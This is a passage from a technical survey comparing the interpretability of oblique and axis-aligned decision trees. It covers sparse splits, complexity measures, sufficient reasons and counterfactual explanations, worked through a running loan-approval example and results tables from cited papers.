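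Good and colleagues train sparse trees by alternating between adjusting a set of weighted sums and regrowing the whole tree, with each sum treated as a single feature. The same sum can therefore appear at several splits, and a reader has to understand it only once. The penalty on a sum's weights grows with the number of training cases that reach its splits, so training favors simplicity most strongly in the sums that affect the most cases.

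They compared these trees with ordinary ones on nine datasets. The oblique trees were more accurate on all nine and had fewer splits on seven. The table shows the range of results with five of the datasets. Its last column gives the accuracy of logistic regression, which uses weighted sums without a tree.

| Dataset (number of features) | Axis-aligned: splits | Axis-aligned: accuracy | Sparse oblique: splits | Sparse oblique: accuracy | Logistic regression: accuracy |
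|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13) | 8.5 | 90.4 | 2.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 13.0 | 93.5 | 1.3 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Sonar (60) | 14.1 | 73.5 | 3.9 | 79.9 | 75.5 |
| Car (21) | 95.3 | 97.7 | 29.0 | 99.2 | 92.6 |
| Heart disease (20) | 13.9 | 70.7 | 19.4 | 81.2 | 82.2 |

The oblique tree for the breast cancer data averages 1.3 splits, so it is little more than a single linear rule, and logistic regression is just as accurate. Logistic regression is also as accurate on the heart disease data, where it is easier to read than a tree of 19 oblique splits. The case for oblique trees is stronger on the Car and Sonar data, where they are more accurate than both a single linear model and an axis-aligned tree, and have far fewer splits than the axis-aligned tree.

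Good and colleagues show how they would read a sparser version of the wine tree, which classified 97.2 per cent of a test sample correctly. Wines with low values for flavanoids, hue and a measure of protein are type 3, and high colour intensity also makes type 3 slightly more likely. Among the rest, wines with little proline and alcohol are type 2 and the others are type 1, though ash has a minor influence. This explanation uses two splits and seven features, and most people could remember it.

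The summary is easier to read than the tree because it leaves out the weights. A reader could not use it to classify a wine with low flavanoids but a high hue. To do that by hand, they would need the weights, the threshold, and the averages and standard deviations that Good and colleagues used to normalise the data.

Zeroing out weights may not be the best approach for images. Good and colleagues argue that smooth shapes are easier to understand than a handful of scattered pixels, even though the shapes contain more non-zero weights. To produce such shapes in their MNIST trees, they also penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring pixels. They display each split as a picture, with positive weights in red and negative ones in blue, and set every threshold to zero. A reader can then judge whether the pen strokes overlap more with the red areas or the blue.

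Their smallest MNIST tree had nine splits and was 92.2 per cent accurate. They report that the smallest tree from alternating optimisation had 16 splits and was 89.8 per cent accurate. Higher accuracy again required many more splits, with 36 for 94.2 per cent and 162 for 96.1 per cent.

The arrangement of the classes can also make a tree easier to read. On images of clothing, the regrown trees put tops, trousers, shoes and bags in separate branches, then divided the tops by features such as sleeve length. If such a tree mistakes a T-shirt for a dress, a reader can see from the neighbouring leaves, without looking at any weights, that the tree correctly placed it among tops without long sleeves. Good and colleagues attribute this arrangement to CART making the most informative split first. They did not see it in a published tree trained by alternating optimisation, which does not require each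 split to separate the classes.

### Using two features per split

Another approach limits every split to two features, as in the loan tree. *Bivariate decision trees* (1996) argued that axis-aligned trees often need so many tests that their readability is open to dispute, and that sums of many features are hard to interpret too. *Bivariate Decision Trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2024) similarly claims that the smaller tree size makes up for the slightly more complex splits.

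The main benefit of limiting a split to two features is that it fits on an ordinary graph. The reader can plot the training cases as points, draw the boundary as a line, and see which cases are close to it. The reader also has only one exchange rate to learn, whereas a split on k features has k − 1 independent ones. No graph can show the whole boundary of a split on more than three features.

Allowing a second feature in each split can reduce the number of splits needed to approximate a boundary such as z = (x + y)/2. A two-feature tree can cut the cube into m equal slabs along y and divide each slab with one slanted split on x and z. The error is 1/(8m), so 13 slabs keep it below 1 per cent.

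| Features allowed per split | Splits needed with these constructions | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 577 | 577 |
| 2 | 25 | 38 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

Allowing a second feature in each split makes most of the splits unnecessary. But if the true rule depends on a sum of many features, a tree with two features per split still has to approximate it in steps, and the reader again has to reconstruct the rule from those steps.

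*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* reports average accuracies at depth 6 of 85.1 per cent for CART and 89.6 per cent for BiCART, a version with two-feature splits. The 4.5-point gap is probably an overestimate, because CART's average covers 26 datasets, while BiCART's excludes three on which it ran out of memory. If CART averaged 65 per cent on those three, for example, its average on the other 23 would be 87.7 per cent, and the gap would shrink to 1.9 points.

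### Replacing the threshold with a curve

The same paper proposes a split that uses only one feature but can send several separate ranges of its values to the same side. In the earlier example of body temperature, one such split can replace two single-threshold splits by sending low and high temperatures to one side and normal temperatures to the other.

To find such a split, the algorithm first trains a small CART tree on the one feature to divide its values into ranges. It then assigns each range to the left or right branch, changing one assignment at a time to lower the impurity. The reader sees the result as a graph of the feature with the ranges in two colours. Since the split has no weights, the reader doesn't have to work out how much of one feature offsets a change in another, and a change of units only relabels the axis.

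This flexibility raises average accuracy at a depth of 6 from CART's 85.1 per cent to 86.2 per cent on the 26 datasets. A version that allows three branches at each split reached 87.8 per cent. The two-feature version, whose ranges are regions on a plane, reached 91.3 per cent, compared with BiCART's 89.6 on the same 23 datasets. On two datasets, its trees of depth 2 matched BiCART trees of depth 6.

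Counting splits can make oblique trees look easier to read than they are. In one published example, which predicts from people's eye movements, three of the splits would each take at least three more splits in an axis-aligned tree. But according to the paper, its splits may take more effort to understand than thresholds on single features.

### Counting terms and understanding them

To compare models with different kinds of splits, researchers need a measure that includes the complexity of each split. Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, propose one for sets of rules. Each rule has one or more conditions, like the splits on a decision path, and adds a fixed amount to the prediction if an input meets all of them. The measure is

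complexity = number of rules + number of conditions + number of non-zero weights.

For a single tree, the last two terms give an axis-aligned split a score of 2 and an oblique split with k features a score of k + 1, so an oblique split on five features counts as much as three axis-aligned splits.

Their example uses measurements of iris flowers to distinguish one species, versicolor, from the others. For each method, they show the smallest set of rules that reduces a normalised measure of error by at least half. Counting the terms in these rules gives the following results:

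| Method | Rules | Conditions | Non-zero weights | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse oblique rules | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| One-feature rules | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Rules extracted from oblique trees | 4 | 7 | 17 | 28 |

The sparse method needs only one rule. The model gives a flower a 91 per cent chance of being versicolor if it meets three conditions: 0.86 times its petal length minus its sepal width is at least −0.5, its petal width is at most 1.8, and its petal length is at most 5.2. Any other flower gets a 1 per cent chance. Without a strong preference for sparsity, oblique conditions gave a more complex model than one-feature conditions did. Behzadimanesh and colleagues report that, across 14 tasks, their models were less complex than those from competing methods, with similar or better accuracy.

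They warn that their measure mainly reflects how much memory a model takes up, not how much mental effort it requires. Multiplying a petal length by 0.86 is harder than comparing it with 5.2, but each counts as one weight. They suggest that some terms could count more than others, but leave the amounts to later work.

Those amounts would have to come from experiments with people. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* cites a 2016 study by Piltaver and colleagues, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, as evidence that longer paths and more leaves make a tree much harder to understand. That study used axis-aligned trees, so it supports preferring the smaller of two trees with equally simple splits, but it can't show how many extra weights a reader would accept for a shorter path. *Empowering Decision Trees* also cites a finding that using one feature repeatedly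 on a path makes its effect harder to understand, which counts against staircases.

How hard a split is to read also depends on which features it combines. *From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that a few oblique splits may be easier to interpret than many axis-aligned ones, especially if the features in each split are intuitively related. In the first of the two loan splits, most people can make sense of income minus twice the debt, since both are amounts of money. In the second, income plus twice the years in the job is just as simple to calculate but has no obvious meaning.

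In the best case, the weighted sum is a quantity readers already know. Behzadimanesh and colleagues trained rules to predict diabetes from the logarithms of measurements in US health survey data. One condition turned out to represent body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. In logarithms, this is log(weight) − 2 log(height). A doctor would recognise it as a single quantity, although the measure of complexity counts two weights.

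Which tree is easier to read may also depend on the task. People given a staircase version of the oblique loan tree might be faster at deciding whether Cleo gets the loan, because they would only compare her income, debt and years in the job with thresholds. People given the oblique tree itself might be faster at working out how much debt she would have to repay to pass the first split, since every thousand repaid adds two points to her score. An experiment that measured only one of these tasks could favor the tree that is worse for the other. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* calls for human-subject studies of its own trees, and claims about oblique trees need the same kind of evidence.

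## Whether the decision path gives the reason for a decision

The features tested on a decision path are always enough to guarantee the prediction, but often some of them make no difference to it. A person can therefore trace a decision through a tree without learning which features it depended on. This problem affects both axis-aligned and oblique trees, and in an oblique tree the split weights don't show which features are unnecessary.

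### Paths that contain more than the reason

Marton's axis-aligned credit tree refuses the 24-year-old customer after tests on loans, balance and age. The tree approves only customers over 26.5, so age alone guarantees the refusal. The customer's loans and balance, which are also on the path, count in the customer's favour.

Age is the sufficient reason for this decision. If f(x) is the tree's prediction for an input x, and v is the input to explain, then a set S of features is sufficient when

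f(x) = f(v) for every possible input x with x_i = v_i for all i in S.

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one of its features is removed. Another sufficient set may have fewer features. A path is redundant if it contains features that can be removed while the remaining ones still form a sufficient set.

The simplest redundant path comes from the rule "x_1 or x_2", where both features are 0 or 1. A tree for this rule tests x_1 first and predicts 1 if x_1 = 1. Otherwise it tests x_2 and predicts 1 if x_2 = 1. The input x_1 = 0, x_2 = 1 goes through both tests, but x_2 = 1 is enough for the prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, found the same pattern in a textbook, where a tree tests whether y > 0.73 and then whether x > 0.64, and predicts "cross" if either condition holds.

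They also showed that a path can contain arbitrarily many unneeded features. Suppose the features come in pairs, and the outcome is 1 if both features in at least one pair are 1. With four features, several standard training programs produce a tree that tests the input 1, 0, 1, 1 on every feature, even though x_3 = 1 and x_4 = 1 are enough to determine the outcome. With n features, a path can contain all n when two are enough.

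For some rules, every correct tree has a path that tests more features than are needed to explain the decision, so better training cannot solve the problem. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* with the rule "at least one of m features is 1". Any correct tree has to test all m features before it can predict 0, because a single untested feature might be 1. An input in which only the last feature on that path is 1 goes through the same m tests and gets the prediction 1, even though that one feature is a sufficient reason for the prediction.

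### How to remove the surplus

To find a sufficient reason in an axis-aligned tree, a program starts with all the features on the path fixed. It then lets one of them take any value and checks whether some input could now reach a leaf with a different prediction. If so, the program fixes the feature again; otherwise it leaves the feature free. After the program has done this once for each feature, the features still fixed are a sufficient reason.

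In the four-feature example, freeing x_1, or both x_1 and x_2, doesn't change the prediction, because x_3 = 1 and x_4 = 1 still guarantee it. But x_3 has to stay fixed, because an input with x_1 = 0 and x_3 = 0 gets the prediction 0. The same reasoning applies to x_4.

One pass over the features is enough because freeing more features can only add to the leaves that are reachable. A feature that the program had to keep fixed early on will therefore still be necessary later, when fewer of the others are fixed.

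Each check is easy in an axis-aligned tree. The path to a leaf allows a range of values for each feature, and the leaf cannot be reached if any fixed value lies outside its range. The total work is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. When Izza and colleagues trained trees with Interpretable AI, a program designed to produce interpretable trees, training took 70 seconds on average and removing the surplus took 0.06 seconds.

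### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues looked for redundant paths in trees trained on 67 public datasets. With Interpretable AI, which they limited to six tests per path, 32.1 per cent of paths were redundant on average. With an older program, ITI (Incremental Tree Induction), which had no such limit, the average was 46.9 per cent. (Both averages also appear in their 2020 paper, which describes 80 datasets, so it is unclear exactly which datasets they cover.)

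Results for individual trees vary widely around the averages. According to the 2020 results, 86 per cent of the paths in the Interpretable AI tree for the Car data were redundant, but none were in its tree for Pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digits. ITI's tree for the Spect data had only eight paths, but seven of them were redundant, and on average 65 per cent of the features on those seven were surplus.

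A path counts as redundant if even one of its features is surplus, and in the shallower trees the surplus was usually small. For the Interpretable AI trees whose results the paper lists, the average share of surplus features on a redundant path was between 17 and 45 per cent, or one to three features on a path with six.

The reduction can be large in deep trees. ITI's tree for a thyroid disease dataset has a path with 40 tests, and Izza and colleagues found three sufficient reasons for its prediction, each with five or six features. Some of this reduction comes from dropping irrelevant features, and some comes from counting each feature only once, because a deep path often tests the same feature several times. For example, one path for the Adult data has 16 tests, although the data have only 12 features.

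Small trees can have redundant paths too. Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and all of them have at least one such path. In the first tree of the 1984 book that introduced CART, two of the four paths are redundant.

Searching for the best small tree does little to prevent redundant paths, which include tests the prediction does not need. In six published trees from programs that do this search, between 28 and 75 per cent of paths were redundant. One of the six trees classifies positions in noughts and crosses. One of its paths checks the centre and all four corners for an x, but the results for the top-right and bottom-right corners are enough to determine the prediction.

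Tests on an axis-aligned path are easier to read than oblique ones, but given these results, a reader can't assume that every test on the path mattered to the decision. This counts against the usual comparison between the two kinds of tree, which treats the axis-aligned path as the standard of clarity.

### The reasons for Ada, Ben and Cleo

The same definition works for oblique trees. To test a candidate reason, an analyst fixes the values of its features, lets the other features vary over their whole ranges, and checks whether any input can still reach a leaf with a different prediction.

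The loan tree approves an applicant if I − 2D ≥ 20 or, failing that, if I + 2J ≥ 80. I ranges from 0 to 100, D from 0 to 50 and J from 0 to 40. The following checks determine the reasons for the decisions on all three applicants.

| Applicant and decision | Values held fixed | Could the decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, approved | Income 85 | No. A refusal needs I + 2J below 80, and income alone exceeds that |
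| Ben, approved | Debt 10, years 5 | Yes. An income of 0 gives −20 and 10, and both fall short |
| Ada, approved | Income 50, debt 10 | No. The first score is 30, whatever the years |
| Ada, approved | Income 50, years 5 | Yes. A debt of 50 gives −50 and 60 |
| Ada, approved | Debt 10, years 5 | Yes. An income of 0 gives −20 and 10 |
| Cleo, refused | Income 40, debt 15 | Yes. After 40 years in the job, the second score is 120 |
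| Cleo, refused | Income 40, years 10 | Yes. With no debt, the first score is 40 |
| Cleo, refused | Debt 15, years 10 | Yes. With an income of 100, the first score is 70 |

Ben's sufficient reason is income alone, Ada's is income and debt, and Cleo's is all three features. The table shows that letting any feature in an applicant's sufficient reason vary could change the decision, so each applicant has only one sufficient reason.

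Ada and Ben follow the same path for different reasons. Debt made no difference to Ben's approval. With the largest possible debt of 50, he would fail the first split with a score of −15 but pass the second with 95. A reader who went by the raw weights would wrongly name debt as the main factor, because it has the larger raw weight in the only split that uses it.

Standardised weights and contributions at the first split can't show that debt was redundant either, because that depends on the second split, which Ben never reached.

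Ben's case is not unusual. Any applicant with an income of at least 80 gets the loan, regardless of their other circumstances. If incomes and debts were spread evenly over their ranges, 44 per cent of applicants who passed the first split would have an income that high. Their path would be redundant even though it has only one split and two features.

### Where the weights do matter

The weights do help to determine sufficient reasons, but only in combination with the input's values and the range of each feature. Take a single split, w·x ≥ c, and an input that passes it with a margin of w·x − c. Suppose the analyst frees feature i. In the worst case, the feature moves to the end of its range that lowers the score most, and the score falls by

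|w_i| × (distance from x_i to the worst end of its range).

The input is certain to pass if these losses, summed over all the free features, are no greater than the margin. Ada passes the first loan split by a margin of 10 points. Freeing her debt could lower her score by 2 × 40 = 80 points, and freeing her income could lower it by 50, so both must stay fixed to guarantee that she passes. Her years in the job have a weight of zero, so freeing them does not change her score.

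Each loss is a contribution, w_i(x_i − r_i), where the reference r_i is the worst possible value of feature i. Unlike the raw weight w_i, the contribution doesn't depend on the feature's units.

A feature with a large weight can therefore be surplus if its value is already close to the worst it can be. Suppose the tree had only one split, which approved anyone with I − 2D ≥ 0, and Ada had a debt of 48 and the maximum income of 100. She would pass with a score of 4. Her debt could rise by at most 2, which would lower her score by 2 × 2 = 4 points, so she would still be approved. Her income would be a sufficient reason for the approval, although debt has twice its weight.

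This calculation is enough for a tree with one split. In a larger tree, an input that fails a split may still reach a leaf with the same prediction, as Ben would, so an analyst has to check every leaf with a different prediction.

### When a computer can find the reasons

In *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied which trees allow an efficient search for sufficient reasons when a split can involve several features. They use the same procedure as for axis-aligned trees, freeing one feature at a time, but the difficulty of checking whether an input can reach a given leaf changes.

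For an oblique tree whose features can take any real value, each of these checks is a linear programme. For the proposal that income is a sufficient reason for Ben's approval, the conditions are

I = 85, 0 ≤ D ≤ 50, 0 ≤ J ≤ 40, I − 2D < 20, I + 2J < 80.

The first three conditions set the fixed value and the ranges, and the last two lead to the only leaf that refuses a loan. If no values meet all the conditions, the reason is sufficient. Computers can solve linear programmes in polynomial time, and the search needs at most one for each pair of a feature and a leaf, so the whole search takes polynomial time too.

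Finding a reason in polynomial time can still take a lot of computation. Panda and colleagues' MNIST tree of depth 8 can have 256 leaves and uses 780 pixels, so a single reason could require almost 200,000 linear programmes, while Ben's requires at most three.

Carbonnel and colleagues stress that this result depends on all the features being real-valued. With yes-or-no features, the same search can be NP-hard. They show why with a tree that checks a list of conditions in turn. An input that fails any condition goes to a leaf marked 1, and an input that meets them all goes to a leaf marked 0. To find out whether an input in class 1 would stay there whatever its features were, an analyst has to determine whether any input can meet all the conditions at once.

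An oblique split on yes-or-no features can express quite general conditions. For instance, p + q − r ≥ 0 means "p or q or not r", since it fails only when p and q are 0 and r is 1. Checking whether a long list of such conditions can all hold at once is the 3-SAT problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The search can therefore be hard even when every split is sparse, with only three features and weights of 1 and −1.

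Limiting splits to two features helps, because Carbonnel and colleagues prove that the search takes polynomial time for any tests on two yes-or-no features. This remains true if the tree also uses tests of the form "at least two of these three", but the problem becomes NP-complete if "at least two of these four" is allowed as well.

The problem is at least as hard in general with whole-number features, because a yes-or-no feature is a whole number limited to 0 or 1. One exception is a tree in which each split uses at most two whole-number features, each with a weight of 1 or −1. The split I − D ≥ 20 meets this condition, but I − 2D ≥ 20 does not because D has a weight of −2.

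These results concern the worst case, and the search may be quick for a small tree. A simple fallback is to treat yes-or-no and whole-number features as if they could take any value in between. If no such input can reach a leaf, no real one can either, so the resulting set of features still guarantees the prediction, though it may contain more features than necessary. For example, if p and q are yes-or-no features coded as 0 or 1, no real input can reach a leaf that requires p + q to lie between 0.5 and 0.9. The linear programme would still find p = 0.7 and q = 0, so the analyst might keep a feature fixed to rule out an impossible case.

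The search is easier for axis-aligned trees. It takes polynomial time whatever kind of features they use, because each of a leaf's conditions involves only one feature.

### Fewer splits with explanations of the same length

If each split involves more features, a shorter path is not necessarily a shorter explanation. Carbonnel and colleagues tested this on 47 datasets, but with logical conditions on pairs of features instead of weighted sums. One of their trees, which judges whether to buy a car, has the test "fewer than three people or less than medium safety".

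One true part is enough to explain why an "or" condition holds, but explaining why it fails requires both false parts. Carbonnel and colleagues estimated that a two-feature test would add 1.4 features to an explanation on average, so they compared depth-5 trees with such tests to axis-aligned trees of depth 7.

| Average over 47 datasets | Axis-aligned, depth up to 7 | Two-feature conditions, depth up to 5 |
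|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test cases (per cent) | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| Size of tree (nodes) | 52.4 | 17.3 |
| Features in the explanation | 3.29 | 3.17 |

The trees with two-feature conditions had a third as many nodes, with similar accuracy and explanations of about the same length. The similar length means little, because the researchers chose the tree depths to produce it. The explanations came from the decision paths and were not necessarily minimal, so the experiment doesn't show how many of their features were unnecessary.

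A decision path can involve many more features than are needed to guarantee the decision. In one of the paper's worked examples, the path for a car with only two seats involves four features, but the number of seats alone guarantees the answer "no".

Explanation lengths are likely to differ between oblique and axis-aligned trees. No single feature makes a test on a weighted sum true, so an explanation taken from the path of an oblique tree would normally include every feature with a non-zero weight in the path's splits. If the root split uses all the features, the explanation would include all of them for every input. Searching for sufficient reasons is more useful in such a tree than in an axis-aligned one, because the path does not narrow the list of features.

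### Objections to sufficient reasons

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. That definition is open to dispute, and they themselves say that interpretability is subjective and has no rigorous definition. A redundant path is still easy to follow, and it can be easier to verify than a sufficient reason. Confirming Ben's approval from the path takes one calculation (85 − 20 = 65, which is above 20), while confirming that his income alone was enough also requires knowing the second split.

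Surplus features can still do harm. Izza and colleagues give the example of unnecessary details distracting a doctor from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis. The path shows what the tree checked, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what the decision depended on. User studies are needed to find out which kind of information helps people more in practice.

A more serious problem is that a sufficient reason has to hold for every possible input, including implausible ones. Ada's reason includes debt only because someone with her income of 50 might owe more than 15. If no real applicant with that income owed more than 15, they would all score at least 50 − 30 = 20 at the first split, and among real applicants her income alone would guarantee approval. The definition therefore tends to make reasons too long when features depend on each other.

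An analyst can deal with this by excluding impossible inputs from the search. One version of Izza and colleagues' method accepts logical rules about which inputs can occur. In an oblique tree with real-valued features, a linear condition such as "debt is at most half of income" becomes another constraint in each linear programme. But someone has to know which conditions always hold, and a wrong one would make the guarantee false. Other researchers require only that the prediction hold with high probability, which gives up the guarantee and needs an assumption about how common each input is.

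One decision can also have many sufficient reasons. Dan, a fourth applicant, has an income of 60, a debt of 5 and 20 years in the job. His income and debt alone guarantee approval because 60 − 10 = 50 passes the first split. His income and years alone also guarantee it, because 60 + 40 = 100 would pass the second. A program that tries to drop debt first will report income and years, while one that tries to drop years first will report income and debt. If a bank reported only one of these reasons, Dan might wrongly conclude that the omitted feature was irrelevant.

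In the experiments of Izza and colleagues, one path with ten tests had 39 sufficient reasons, each with two to four features. A single oblique split can have far more. Suppose the split passes anyone who answers yes to at least 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If someone answers yes to 80, any 50 of those answers guarantee a pass, so each set of 50 is a sufficient reason, and there are about 9 × 10²¹ such sets. An axis-aligned tree with one split always has exactly one sufficient reason for a decision.

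Reporting the reason with the fewest features would narrow the choice, but finding it is NP-hard even for axis-aligned trees, and in the questionnaire all the reasons have the same number of features. It may be better to report the features that belong to every reason, which are those that could reverse the decision if they alone changed. For Dan, that is income, while the questionnaire has no such feature because changing one answer could not have reversed the decision.

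Finally, a list of features leaves out how they combine. From "income and debt", Ada can't tell how far her income and debt could change before the decision did, and the guarantee strictly covers only people with exactly her income of 50 and her debt of 10. For axis-aligned trees, Izza and colleagues replace exact values with the ranges on the path. In their example, a tree predicts that a 25-year-old with two prior offences will reoffend. The sufficient reason becomes "two or three prior offences and an age of at most 25", which covers many more people and is just as easy to read.

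An oblique split does not provide ranges of this kind. Ada's approval would follow from an income of at least 50 and a debt of at most 15, but also from at least 40 and at most 10, or at least 45 and at most 12.5. None of these pairs of ranges includes the others, and there are infinitely many more. The split, I − 2D ≥ 20, covers them all. Once the search has established that Ada's approval depended on income and debt, the weights show how much income offsets each unit of debt, which the list leaves out.

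## What would have changed the decision

To learn how to get the loan, Cleo needs a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to an input, by a stated measure, that gives a different prediction. Knowing that her refusal depended on all three of her features doesn't give her this. A split's weights help to find the change, because they give the direction of the shortest move across the split's boundary. In a whole tree, however, the smallest change can depend on splits that the input never reached.

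### The shortest way across a boundary

If an applicant's features change by Δ, the score at a split changes by w·Δ. Among all moves of the same length, the one in the direction of w raises the score most. An input that is s points short of the threshold therefore reaches the boundary by the shortest route with the move

Δ = s·w / ‖w‖²,

which has length s/‖w‖ and changes each feature in proportion to its weight.

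Cleo has an income of 40 thousand, a debt of 15 thousand and 10 years in her job. She is 10 points short at the first loan split, I − 2D ≥ 20, where ‖w‖² is 5. The shortest move that passes it is 2 thousand more income and 4 thousand less debt, which has a length of 4.47 and brings her score to 42 − 22 = 20. At the second split, I + 2J ≥ 80, she is 20 points short, and the shortest move is 4 thousand more income and 8 more years in her job, with a length of 8.94. If she can change only one feature, she can pass the first split with 5 thousand less debt or 10 thousand more income, or the second with 10 more years in her job.

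Adding thousands of euros to years in this way is arbitrary, and Cleo may find some changes much harder than others. The cheapest change depends on how she counts the cost:

| Cost | Cheapest change | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line length | Income +2, debt −4 | 4.47 |
| Largest single change | Income +3.33, debt −3.33 | 3.33 |
| Sum of the changes | Debt −5 | 5 |
| Sum, with debt and years counting three times | Income +10 | 10 |
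| Sum, with a year counting a quarter | Years +10 | 2.5 |
| Length in standard deviations (20, 5 and 10) | Income +8, debt −1 | 0.45 |

Under the last measure of change, income changes eight times as much as debt, although debt has twice the weight of income. When a year counts as only a quarter, the smallest change that would alter the decision is at the second split instead of the first.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the third row. For a single linear rule, if the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to each feature, the smallest change that flips the decision can be made by altering only the feature with the largest weight. The paper also shows how much a counterfactual reveals about the rule. If size is straight-line length, the move (+2, −4) reveals the ratio of the weights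 and its endpoint reveals the threshold, so one answer is enough to reconstruct the boundary. Advice to repay 5 thousand, which minimizes the sum of absolute changes, reveals much less. With measures of that kind, the paper's method needs one more query than there are features.

### Searching the tree leaf by leaf

Crossing a boundary isn't always enough in a tree, because the leaf on the other side may give the same prediction. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada solve the problem exactly in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021). Their method relies on the fact that every input belongs to exactly one leaf. The closest input with the wanted prediction must therefore be the closest point of some leaf with that prediction. The algorithm has four steps:

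1. List the leaves that give the wanted prediction.
2. For each one, collect the inequalities on the path from the root to that leaf. Together they describe a region with flat sides.
3. Find the cheapest point in each region.
4. Keep the cheapest of these points.

Two leaves in the loan tree approve applicants. For the one behind the second split, the third step is to minimise

(I − 40)² + (D − 15)² + (J − 10)²

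subject to I − 2D ≤ 20, I + 2J ≥ 80 and the limits of the three features. This is a convex quadratic programme, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably because any solution that is best among its neighbours is best overall. If the cost is a sum of absolute changes, the problem becomes a linear programme. (Strictly, this leaf requires I − 2D to be below 20, so a solution on that boundary needs a tiny extra step.)

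Ben's case shows why the program has to search the whole leaf. Suppose an auditor asks what would have made the tree refuse Ben, who has an income of 85, a debt of 10 and 5 years in his job. He passed the only split on his path by 45 points, and the shortest move back across it is 9 thousand less income and 18 thousand more debt. But he would then score 76 + 10 = 86 at the second split and still get the loan. The nearest point of the refusal leaf is at an income of 75, a debt of 27.5 and 2.5 years in the job, where both boundaries meet. (He would have to go very slightly further, since applicants on a boundary pass.)

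The easiest change therefore includes years in the job, which have a weight of zero in the only split on Ben's path. In a larger tree, the nearest suitable leaf may be in a distant branch, and most of the splits that define it may not be on the original path. The weights on that path alone therefore aren't enough to work out what would have changed the decision.

An analyst can rule out some changes by adding conditions to each programme. The condition J = 10 keeps Cleo's length of service fixed, and J ≥ 10 prevents it from falling. Such conditions sometimes leave a programme with no solution. If Ben's income must stay at 85, no change to his debt or length of service leads to a refusal, because his income is a sufficient reason for the approval.

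Categorical features need extra constraints. Suppose the bank uses the earlier version of the first split with a bonus for home owners, I − 2D + 15H ≥ 20, and Cleo rents. If the program treats H as an ordinary number, the smallest change it finds raises H from 0 to 0.65 and changes income and debt by less than 0.1 each, but H has no meaning between 0 and 1. The program must therefore restrict H to 0 or 1. For a feature with several categories, it must also set exactly one of the category columns to 1. These constraints make it a mixed-integer program, which is NP-hard in general, though solvers often handle practical cases quickly. The analyst must still decide how much a change in each category should count. With H coded as 0 or 1 and no adjustment, buying a home would count as much as repaying one thousand euros.

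The search is practical for a single tree because it needs at most one programme per leaf. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) note in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests* that a single tree, particularly an oblique one, rarely has more than several hundred leaves.

### The simpler search in an axis-aligned tree

Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree is a box, so the program can find the leaf's nearest point one feature at a time. If a feature's current value lies within the box's range for that feature, it stays the same. Otherwise it moves to the nearer end of the range.

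This rule works for any cost that is a sum of convex costs, one for each feature. The feature costs then affect which leaf has the lowest total cost to reach, but not where the nearest point lies within a box-shaped leaf. With oblique leaves, they can affect both, as Cleo's different routes across the first split show.

The path through an axis-aligned tree can also leave out some of the changes needed to reverse a decision. Suppose a customer in Marton's credit example is 24, has no loan with the bank and has a balance of 8,000. The tree refuses this customer at the balance test without checking age. But the only leaf that approves customers requires a balance of at least 10,354.5 and an age above 26.5, so the customer would need at least 2,354.5 more in the account and would also have to be more than two and a half years older.

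The axis-aligned answer gives separate targets, which are easy to follow but can't be traded against each other. Cleo can trade repayment against income, and once she knows that the first split is the one to cross, its weights describe every alternative on that boundary. If she repays 3 thousand instead of 4, for example, she needs 4 thousand more income instead of 2. A single counterfactual does not include this information.

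### Forests and margins for error

The leaf-by-leaf search becomes impractical for a forest, because every combination of leaves from different trees can form its own region. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested a forest of 30 oblique trees on MNIST. Each tree had about 149 leaves, which gives up to 10⁶⁵ combinations. Most of these regions are empty, but the number of non-empty ones still grows exponentially with the number of trees.

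They search only the regions that contain at least one known case. For the MNIST forest, this left 50,711 regions, and the search took 152 seconds per counterfactual. For a breast cancer forest, it left 60 regions and took 0.07 seconds. This search no longer guarantees the smallest change, but simply picking the nearest known case with the wanted prediction gave changes 1.2 to 3 times as long on the four datasets.

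Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, give an exact method for forests that expresses the whole forest as one mixed-integer programme. The programme can include oblique splits, although they tested it only on axis-aligned forests. Feature tweaking, an approximate method for those forests, was slower on every dataset where it found an answer. Its changes were 1.4 to 31.7 times as large as necessary, and on two datasets it found none that worked. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) speeds up the exact search by dividing the input space into regions in advance and then looking for the nearest one. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares exact solvers and offers guidance on which to use.

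*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) also applies the leaf-by-leaf method, but to trees with more complicated splits. The inputs are the numbers that define an optimisation problem, and each split tests whether a particular solution meets all of the problem's constraints. The search again finds the nearest point in each suitable leaf and keeps the best.

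A counterfactual normally lies on a decision boundary, so falling slightly short of it leaves the decision unchanged. If Cleo raised her income by 2 thousand but repaid 3.9 thousand instead of 4, the tree would still refuse her. In *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change that still works if every feature misses its target by up to a chosen amount. Their method covers trees with oblique splits.

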